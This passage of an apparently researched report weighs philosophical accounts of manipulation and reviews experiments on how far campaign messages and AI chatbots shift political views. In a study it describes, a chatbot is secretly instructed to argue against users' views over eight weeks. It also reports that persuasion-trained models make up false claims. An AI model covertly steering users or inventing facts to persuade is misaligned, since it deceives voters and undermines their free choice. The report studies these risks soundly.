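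Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". In their example, one group of friends parades martinis in front of a woman who should not drink. Another group wants her to stay sober and posts articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will see them, without telling her why. The second group improves her decision, but it is the only one that manipulates her, because she cannot take account of an influence she does not know about.

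Susser and colleagues' main political case is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that built personality profiles of American voters from Facebook data. A co-founder said it had set out to "target their inner demons". They call the practice manipulative because voters had little reason to suspect that the firm had tailored its advertisements to them, or how. Their argument does not depend on the firm having changed the result of the 2016 election, and they say the extent of its effect is still unknown.

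An open guilt trip is the obvious counterexample to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who cannot resist it has been coerced, while someone who can resist but gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. This seems too neat, because it leaves no room for someone who could have resisted, knew what was happening and still feels used. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hardly anyone knows exactly how a message affects them, so almost any influence is partly hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that people get by on reliable assumptions. Smokers, for example, can guess why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture, but if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put it there, they would rightly feel manipulated.

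### Where the accounts disagree

Applied to the candidate's four messages, the accounts give different verdicts.

| Message | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood leaflet | Only on the loose reading | No, if she thinks the fear fits the risk | No | No |
| Ferry attack | Unclear, since readers do reason, but from a partial record | Yes, if she knows the later vote matters | No | Depends on what readers expect of a leaflet |
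| Loyalty letter | Only on the loose reading | Depends on whether she thinks loyalty is a good reason | Yes, if it threatens disapproval | No |
| Timed text | Yes, if the anxiety does the persuading | Yes | No | Yes |

The timed text is the hardest to defend. In a similar example from Noggle, Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, because she will be easier to bully when she is anxious. The reminder is accurate, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. Susser and colleagues would object that the text's readers do not know why it reached them that evening. They object in the same way to the targeting reportedly described in a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which would have let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt worthless. Facebook denied offering any such service.

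Both objections depend on the subject of the message. If the candidate's text had explained her plan for the ferry workers, their worry would have been relevant to it, and they could easily have guessed why she wrote that night. So a rule against contacting anxious people would be too broad, because people often most need to hear from politicians when something has gone wrong.

The accounts are more evenly divided on the loyalty letter. Its aim is quite open, so it is not hidden influence. Under the trickery account, whether it is manipulative depends on what the candidate believes. If the next council will divide up fishing quotas, "stand together" may be shorthand for a shared interest that she thinks is a good reason to vote for her. If she privately thinks the crews would do better under her rival, she is offering them a reason she considers bad. Under the pressure account, the wording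 matters. A sentence such as "everyone will know who broke ranks" would turn an appeal to solidarity into a threat of disapproval.

In the ferry attack, the candidate hides the fact that there was a second vote. Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation, such as a charity not mentioning how much of each donation goes on salaries. The hidden-influence account is less decisive, because most people assume that a campaign leaflet gives only one side. They are therefore unlikely to mistake it for a full record, but that doesn't help them guess that there was a second vote. The omission would be harder to defend if the candidate made the leaflet look like a neutral voting guide. Whitfield's *On the concept of political manipulation* describes a similar case, in which a lobbying group makes its mailings look like utility bills.

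On all of these accounts, addressing a narrow group does not by itself make a message manipulative. Susser and colleagues, who worry most about targeting, treat it as making hidden influence worse. OpenAI's ban on persuasive messages aimed at a demographic group therefore needs some other justification.

### Emotional appeals and true statements

Emotional appeals are not necessarily manipulative, because emotions help people to reason by directing their attention. As Noggle puts it, fear makes a person notice the tornado coming towards her. Similarly, a harbour household that has never thought about the sea wall may judge the election better after a fright. If the danger is real and the fear is in proportion to it, the photograph of the kitchen corrects a mistake. Many of Churchill's wartime speeches were meant to stir people, and hardly anyone thinks that made them manipulative.

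Whether an appeal is fair depends on the facts and on what the sender believes. In Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, a child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice hints that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, might start a war. The advertisement's purpose was obvious, and Noggle finds nothing deceptive in its appeal to fear, though writers often cite it as a classic of manipulation. To show that it was manipulative, a critic would have to argue that the danger was exaggerated or that Johnson's team did not believe in it.

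The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that an appeal to emotion is not manipulative if the speaker feels the emotion for the reason she gives her audience. A politician who fears immigration because he expects new citizens to vote for the other party, but tells voters to fear it because of crime, fails this test even though his fear is genuine. The test is harder to apply to a letter that an assistant drafted and a candidate skimmed than to a speech she gives herself, since the feeling in the letter may have come from neither of them.

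Accuracy does not rule out manipulation either. Red herrings can be true, and a speaker can bury one important fact under twenty trivial ones. The wording of a fact can also change its effect. There is some evidence that patients are more willing to have an operation when they are told it has a 90% survival rate than when they are told it has a 10% death rate. But every message leaves things out, so a rule against selecting facts would prohibit all leaflets. A more workable test is whether the missing fact would change what the stated one seems to show. Readers will take the rival's first ferry vote as evidence that he does not care about the ferry. His second ferry vote would change that impression, but his vote on library opening hours would not.

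### Intention, method and effect

Noggle argued in 1996 that whether influence is manipulative depends on the speaker's intention. Reminding someone of a danger is good counsel if the speaker thinks the danger matters, but manipulation if she does not. Noggle's reason was partly practical. The speaker always knows what she is trying to do, so she can follow a rule about it, but other people usually can't tell what she intends. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, an observer would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones already was, how much anger Smith thought reasonable, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle concluded that a society should teach people to examine their own motives and not rely much on blame or punishment.

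In campaigns, it may be unclear whose intention counts. Dozens of people can work on one advertisement, and Noggle asks whether it is manipulative if most of them think the argument is bad, or only if the person with the final say does. Software makes this harder to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever wins more votes for a candidate. Without anyone choosing them, it could settle on tactics that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same question about text from a model whose user did not intend to manipulate anyone.

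One response is to count carelessness, and not only intention, as enough for manipulation. According to Michael Klenk, a person manipulates when she tries to influence someone without caring whether her method gives that person any reason to agree. Marcia Baron similarly thinks it is enough to want a result and be reckless about how one gets it. This would cover a candidate who tells an assistant to write whatever wins the most votes and sends the result unread. It would also complicate the view of the American consultants who considered it ethical to optimise advertisements for persuasiveness, because a campaign that tests several honest arguments against each other has shown some care over method, while one that tests anything at all and keeps the winner has not.

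Effects are also a poor guide to manipulation. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation, like deception, has happened only if it worked, but they admit that this often can't be proved. For practical purposes, they instead judge "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate. This also avoids excusing a campaign because its trick failed, or blaming it because an honest warning upset a nervous reader.

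That leaves method, which recent work on AI has mostly focused on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it by its process, as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The word "deliberately" makes intention part of the definition again, but an evaluator can at least look for the process in a transcript.

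An assistant that sees only a request can examine part of the method. It can compare the flood leaflet with the engineers' report if the candidate supplies the report. It can notice the second ferry vote if the material she pastes in includes it, and it can leave out a line about people who break ranks. It can't know whether she believes her own claims. It can detect almost nothing wrong with the timed text, because a request for a short message about burglary figures looks ordinary. The schedule makes the message manipulative, and the assistant will see the schedule only if it also does the sending.

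Sometimes a request reveals the user's intention to manipulate, as in OpenAI's example of someone who wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. Otherwise an assistant has to judge by technique, and Noggle argues that no technique is manipulative in itself, since each can also serve honest advice. An assistant that follows a rule based on technique will therefore refuse some sincere candidates and help some cynical ones. That is a reason to keep the rule narrow and to leave candidates responsible for their intentions, which only they know.

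### What campaigns owe to voters

Calling a message manipulative does not quite prove that it is wrong. Most philosophers think manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. The objection is stronger in elections than in everyday life, because governments claim their authority from voters' choices.

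James Fishkin, a political scientist who defends deliberative democracy, holds that a message manipulates a voter if its sender means to change her views in a way she would not accept after thinking about it under good conditions. Enough such messages distort the public will an election is supposed to express. Citizens are therefore owed reasons they can examine and answer. To examine a reason, a voter needs to see the evidence and know who is speaking. Answering it usually requires opponents and reporters to see the message too, which is one objection to messages that reach only a few households.

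Dowding turned the ideal into two conditions. First, a speaker should offer only the reasons that convince her. Second, she should enter the discussion to find the truth or reach agreement, ready to change her own mind. The island candidate's speech might well meet the first condition, but it would fail the second because she is there to win. Nearly every campaign speech would fail it too. That does not make the speech manipulative. Dowding meant his conditions to guarantee that a message is free of manipulation, but a message can fail them without being manipulative.

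Critics reply that such standards do not suit campaigns. Bagg and Tranvik (2019), in *An Adversarial Ethics of Campaigns and Elections*, argue that strict norms of honesty are unenforceable and force ethical candidates "either to quit or lose". In their view, elections are harder to keep clean than other contests because no central regulator can stop an arms race. They would give candidates more freedom in how they appeal to voters, provided the candidates respect social and political pluralism. On that view, the loyalty letter would probably be acceptable, but a letter saying that newcomers are not real islanders would not. Thompson (2019), in *The Political Ethics of Political Campaigns*, also doubts that campaigns should be occasions for deliberation, and asks instead whether they leave voters able to choose freely.

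Nathaniel Klemp puts ordinary campaigning in a middle category he calls strategic persuasion, which is less desirable than deliberation but has a legitimate place in politics. The flood leaflet and the candidate's speech clearly belong there, while the timed text does not. Campaigns have always used emotion and selective facts, but that does not justify the text. Noggle makes a similar point about nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. Passengers on a crowded train cannot help jostling each other, but that does not entitle anyone to shove someone deliberately.

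Bagg and Tranvik's worry about arms races applies differently to an AI company than to a candidate. A candidate who gives up a dirty tactic alone may lose to a rival who keeps using it, but a company can refuse the tactic to all its customers at once. This only partly protects the candidate, because the rival can switch to a more permissive assistant or an open-weight model.

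## How many votes can messages move, and does AI move more?

Experiments can test OpenAI's worry about increasingly persuasive models by measuring how many votes messages change, and whether AI changes more than the leaflets, advertisements and canvassers campaigns already use.

A campaign can gain votes by persuading people to switch from the rival or by getting supporters to the polls who would otherwise have stayed at home. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because the rival also loses one, while each extra supporter who votes changes it by one. Researchers usually study persuasion and turnout separately, and a method that works for one may do little for the other.

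### What human campaigns achieve

Field experiments, which test real campaigns on real voters, suggest that persuasion is very hard. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 US experiments. In most, campaigns contacted randomly selected voters by post, phone, advertisement or a knock on the door. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 voters. The margin of error included zero, and its upper end was one vote in 175. Where possible, Kalla and Broockman counted only voters the campaign had reached, so unanswered doors do not explain the result.

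They added nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. Its canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. Campaigns hope chatbots will adapt to each voter in much the same way, but the average effect of these conversations on candidate choice was again zero.

Kalla and Broockman argue that by polling day voters have already heard most of what they care to remember, and that party loyalty settles the choice for most of them. Their other results fit this explanation. Contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points in ballot measures, which have no party labels, and 4.5 points in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, though the primary estimate has a wide margin of error. Contact long before a general election also seemed to move votes by about two points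 when researchers measured it straight away, but the effect had disappeared in the studies that checked again later.

There are exceptions. Working America used early experiments to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition, according to a research summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). In another study, a candidate who knocked on doors in person gained about 21 points, but given the margin of error, the gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 41 points.

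Advertisements have small effects too. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people. They showed some participants a campaign advertisement and others one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. On average, a campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The effects varied little with the message, the sponsor, the viewer's party or the stage of the race.

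Campaigns run similar tests but rarely publish them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, obtained the complete archive of one testing company, Swayable. It held 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved voting intention by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, and in races for lower offices by 1.2 points in 2020 and 2.3 points in 2018.

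Advertisements were often 50% more or less persuasive than average, and neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb reliably predicted which ones would do well. A campaign therefore has to test many versions to find a good one, and AI has made versions cheap to produce. But Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects when people see advertisements outside a survey and can look away. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment on advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

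Longer conversations can change some attitudes for months. In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and tells a story of her own. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that, in a field experiment with 501 voters in Miami, conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. They later found that choices between candidates were much harder to change than this attitude towards a group of people.

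Messages raise turnout more dependably, but the gains from texts are also small. In the 2018 American midterms, texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters for every 1,000 people, compared with a control group, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. A campaign gains only if the extra voters support it, so it has to choose carefully whom to text.

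### What a conversation with AI does in an experiment

Experiments with chatbots have found much larger effects. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved agreement by almost 12 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than when they wrote a 200-word text on the issue.

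These are points on a scale of agreement, so they do not show how many people changed sides, and the same average can come from very different reactions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment in which people gave their view after each message from GPT-5. About half barely moved, while the others shifted substantially early on and then moved part of the way back.

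Hackenburg and colleagues also found that using ten times as much computing power in initial training added only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Later training designed for persuasion could add more, increasing the effect by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model of that size on its own computer.

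Models told to rely on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to imitate deep canvassing were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Personalising the argument added less than half a point.

Most of these issues were policies, and a voter's choice between two famous politicians may be harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this with chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates in an election. More than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, and the chatbots shifted these ratings by a couple of points, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively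 sway voters* that in many cases chatbots moved the other side's voters by ten points or more. The largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. As in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, voters were easier to move on a ballot measure than in a contest between parties.

Lin's team also counted people who changed their stated voting intention, which allows a rough comparison with advertisements. About one person in 25 did so in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The American figure, about four percentage points, is several times the average effect of a presidential advertisement. The experiment there took place in the run-up to the 2024 election, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Field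 experiments suggest that messages sent at that stage change almost no votes. But the participants had agreed to a conversation about the candidates, and they stated their intentions soon after it ended.

Comparisons between separate studies are also risky, because the participants and settings differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and a campaign advertisement in one survey. Some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Chatbots also did better at arguing against a higher minimum wage, with an effect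 of 13.6 points compared with 5.9 for human persuasion. However, a technical fault had removed the video from that part of the survey, so the 5.9 figure came from an earlier study.

The ratio between the chatbots' effect and the video's is more informative than the size of either. The short video won over more than 13% of viewers, far more than the average presidential advertisement does, which suggests that opinions on this issue were easy to move in a survey. On the same issue and in the same survey, the chatbots were about one and a half times as effective as the video. Some of that advantage may come from the extra attention a conversation demands, since the median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The models also argued the assigned position every time, even when it went against the economic interests of users who earned the minimum wage.

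Some experiments have found no clear benefit from conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that an exchange encouraging people to think through the issue was not clearly more persuasive than a generic AI message. They used older models than those in Chen and colleagues' survey, which may explain part of the difference in results.

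### AI against skilled human persuaders

A campaign without AI can still use skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters and canvassers, in text conversations on British policy issues. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Effects are in points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement.

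| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, AI still led by about four points. No one in the debating and tournament groups had an estimated effect above the AI average.

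The contest took place in text, where AI has an advantage it would not have on a doorstep. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Canvassers usually work in person, and a text chat removes any effect of their tone of voice or willingness to turn up. The experiment is therefore good evidence about text campaigns but weaker evidence that a campaign should replace its door-to-door volunteers with AI.

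### Why facts persuade and why accuracy suffers

Slowing the AI down also cut the number of checkable claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

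A longer list of facts may persuade more because each fact adds a little to the case. It may also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, so a parent who ignores nine points about taxes may respond to the tenth, about schools. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. In the first two cases the listener is responding to reasons, but in the third a long list can persuade her even if none of its arguments does. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, though the difference matters a good deal in judging whether the method is manipulative.

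Fact-heavy persuasion can become less accurate because each side of a question has a limited number of good facts. A model that has to keep producing facts will use up the strong ones and move on to weak, doubtful or invented ones. David Rand, a senior author of Lin's study and of the 2025 study of 19 models, told Scientific American that a model in this position starts "grasping at straws and making up claims". When Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 study's conversations, they found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

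Listeners do little to correct this. In the contest with human experts, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. Training a model to change minds will therefore not discourage false claims unless someone checks the facts separately.

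This loss of accuracy is a tendency that some models avoid. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. In Lin's election experiments, the models mostly kept to the facts, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models. Using facts doesn't always make models more persuasive, either. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same fact-based instructions as the 2025 study and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instructions made GPT-4.1 much less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17 points to 13.

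This creates a problem for rules against deception. If a candidate tells a chatbot to argue with plenty of evidence, the chatbot may tell voters false things even if nobody meant to mislead them. Anthropic's policy would cover that case, but Google's might not, because it applies only when the aim is to deceive.

### From opinions to actions

A voter who has changed her mind may still not vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to act. They assigned 14,779 British adults to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To be counted as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A persuasive conversation raised the share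 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with an unrelated conversation.

In conversations about a petition, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for it but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Facts still raised signing by 16 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act, or to agree to small steps first, raised it more, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by almost 24 points.

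Support rose mainly among people who had not backed the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Campaigns similarly separate the people they try to persuade from those they remind to vote. An experiment that measures only opinions would therefore miss much of what AI might do for a campaign with many lukewarm supporters.

Signing a petition takes a few minutes, though, and the participants already had the link on screen. Voting may require a trip on a particular day, and neither experiment measured turnout. The same caution applies to a fundraising test in the contest with human experts, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on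 a new decision to donate.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study of 19 models, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In Lin's American election experiment, about a third remained, according to News Central TV. The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

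If effects last for months, participants probably weren't just being polite to the researchers. But a conversation in spring may have little effect on how someone votes in autumn, so campaigns have a reason to wait until the last few weeks before an election. Human campaigners have found candidate choices hardest to change in those weeks.

### What happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes

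Nearly all these AI experiments paid people to have a persuasive conversation, but people seldom start one about politics on their own. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one conversation in 10,000.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and voice conversation, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the platform, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. They paid participants to hold at least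 ten conversations a week on subjects of their choice.

The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few people have firm opinions on it and because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. In one group, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of the policy whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. A control group used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The remaining participants also used the ordinary chatbot, but ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

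Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, covert persuasion changed the result by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

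One reason for the gap is that the chatbot never mentioned basic income to many people in the covert group. After five weeks, it had raised the subject with only a third of them. The researchers then put an economics story and suggested questions about money on every participant's home page, but by the end of the eight weeks the chatbot still had not mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

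Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of the instruction was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. The most likely explanation is that the covert arguments were too brief. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

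Timing also matters, because participants gave their views immediately after the open conversation, whereas some had heard the covert arguments weeks before they were surveyed. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as a causal estimate, because the people in that group differed in how they used the chatbot. Still, the larger effect suggests that some of the persuasion had worn off before the final survey.

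People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade users covertly might sway more of them, but it would also be easier to catch.

The experiment addresses the fear that an AI company could quietly steer the people who use its assistant. A campaign, by contrast, chooses whom to contact and can raise the election in its first message. Once a voter is willing to talk, the campaign's chatbot is more like the open conversation than the covert one. But the researchers paid people to take part in the open conversation, so its effect doesn't show how many voters would answer a stranger's text about an election.

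Basic income is also a low-profile policy, and most people know which party they support long before they have an opinion on it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. However, the study may underestimate what a determined company could do. They gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

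### The effect per conversation and the effect per voter contacted

A survey experiment measures the effect per conversation, because the researchers find people willing to talk to a chatbot before assigning anyone to one. A campaign has to find those people itself, so it needs to know the effect per voter contacted. That is roughly the share of contacted voters who have a proper conversation, multiplied by the effect on those who do and by the fraction of that effect that lasts until polling day.

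Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 10,000 voters and 5% of them (an invented figure) have a full conversation. If one in 25 of those 500 changes their vote, as in Lin's American experiment, the campaign gains 20 votes, or two for every 1,000 voters it contacted. If the conversations happen a month before the election and only a third of the effect lasts, it keeps about seven. For comparison, the texts in the 2018 midterms brought out 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people, although winning over a rival's voter changes the margin by twice as much as getting a supporter to vote who would have stayed at home.

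The number of votes a chatbot gains depends heavily on the reply rate. If only 1% of voters talk to it, the immediate gain falls from 20 votes to four, and a model twice as persuasive would raise that to only eight. The people who reply may also be unusual. Those who enjoy discussing politics often have firm opinions, while the undecided voters a campaign most wants may delete the message. A leaflet or an advertisement has less effect on each person who sees it, but it doesn't need a reply. Whether the chatbot's small gain is worth pursuing depends on the price of each conversation and the margin between the candidates.

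## Does tailoring a message to the voter make it more persuasive?

A campaign that cannot reach more voters can try to make each contact more persuasive by tailoring the message to the recipient. Experiments on tailoring have found effects ranging from a large gain in persuasion to a possible loss, mainly because researchers have compared different things.

### Three ways to choose a message

A campaign can test several messages and send the most persuasive one to everybody. It can also microtarget, which means sending different prewritten messages to different kinds of voters. Or it can tailor, which means writing a new message for each person or group. Many researchers also call tailoring "microtargeting", which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

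Suppose half the voters in a town are parents and half are pensioners. A leaflet about schools wins over 4% of the parents who read it and 1% of the pensioners. A leaflet about buses wins over 1% of the parents and 3% of the pensioners. Sending everyone the schools leaflet wins over 2.5% of readers, and sending everyone the buses leaflet wins over 2%. Sending parents the schools leaflet and pensioners the buses leaflet wins over 3.5%. If the schools leaflet had also done better than the buses leaflet among pensioners, tailoring would have added nothing. Tailoring helps only when groups respond differently. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign and found that the effects varied little with the viewer's party.

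A campaign also has to know which leaflet suits which group. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that people are bad at predicting how a message will affect someone unlike themselves. He suggests that young, highly political campaign staff wrongly assume that what works on them will work on swing voters.

### Choosing among finished advertisements

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested microtargeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They ran their experiments in 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people took part in the first stage, which covered two policies, an immigration bill and universal basic income. Some watched one of many video advertisements about a policy, while a control group read basic information about it. The researchers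 used the results to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on each person.

They then tested the model on more than 5,000 people. Some saw the advertisement the model had picked for them, and others saw the one that had done best overall or one chosen at random. The model's choice was up to 70% more effective than the best single advertisement. Models that used only one trait, such as party affiliation, did as well as models that used up to four.

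The benefit of targeting also depended heavily on the issue. Velez and colleagues note that advertisements shifted opinion on basic income regardless of how Tappin's team chose them, but clearly shifted opinion on immigration only when the team targeted them.

A 70% gain adds few votes when the original effect is small. If a campaign's best advertisement moved voting intention by 0.7 points, about the average for the 2016 presidential advertisements, a gain of that size would bring it to 1.2 points, or five more votes per 1,000 viewers. Few campaigns could match the researchers' data. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, points out that an online retailer soon learns who bought its goods, whereas a campaign rarely finds out whose vote it changed.

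### Writing a new message for each voter

Language models can write a new message for each voter, so tailoring no longer requires a stock of finished advertisements. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. Most of them then received a 200-word argument written by GPT-4 on one of four issues. Some arguments were tailored using between one and nine of the person's facts, some were tailored using false facts, and some were not tailored at all. A control group received no argument. The table shows how much each type of message changed support for the position it argued, in percentage points compared with the control group.

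| Issue | Untailored | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The average gap between the untailored and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that tailoring generally backfires. It does suggest that tailoring a message to a wrong guess about the reader makes it less persuasive, since the untailored messages had twice the effect of the wrongly tailored ones. Each extra fact about the reader added only 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

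Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may simply appeal to most people. GPT-4's picture of what a group believes may also have been crude, so that a message for a young Democrat came out as a stereotype. They used the model as it was in July 2023 and thought later models might do better.

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues also found little or no advantage from tailoring. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 people, and another on whether teachers should bring their own views into the classroom, with 1,819. A single untailored message, a message tailored to the reader's background and politics, and a six-turn argument with the AI all moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 points between methods, so any advantage from tailoring was probably smaller than that.

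### Matching personality and moral values

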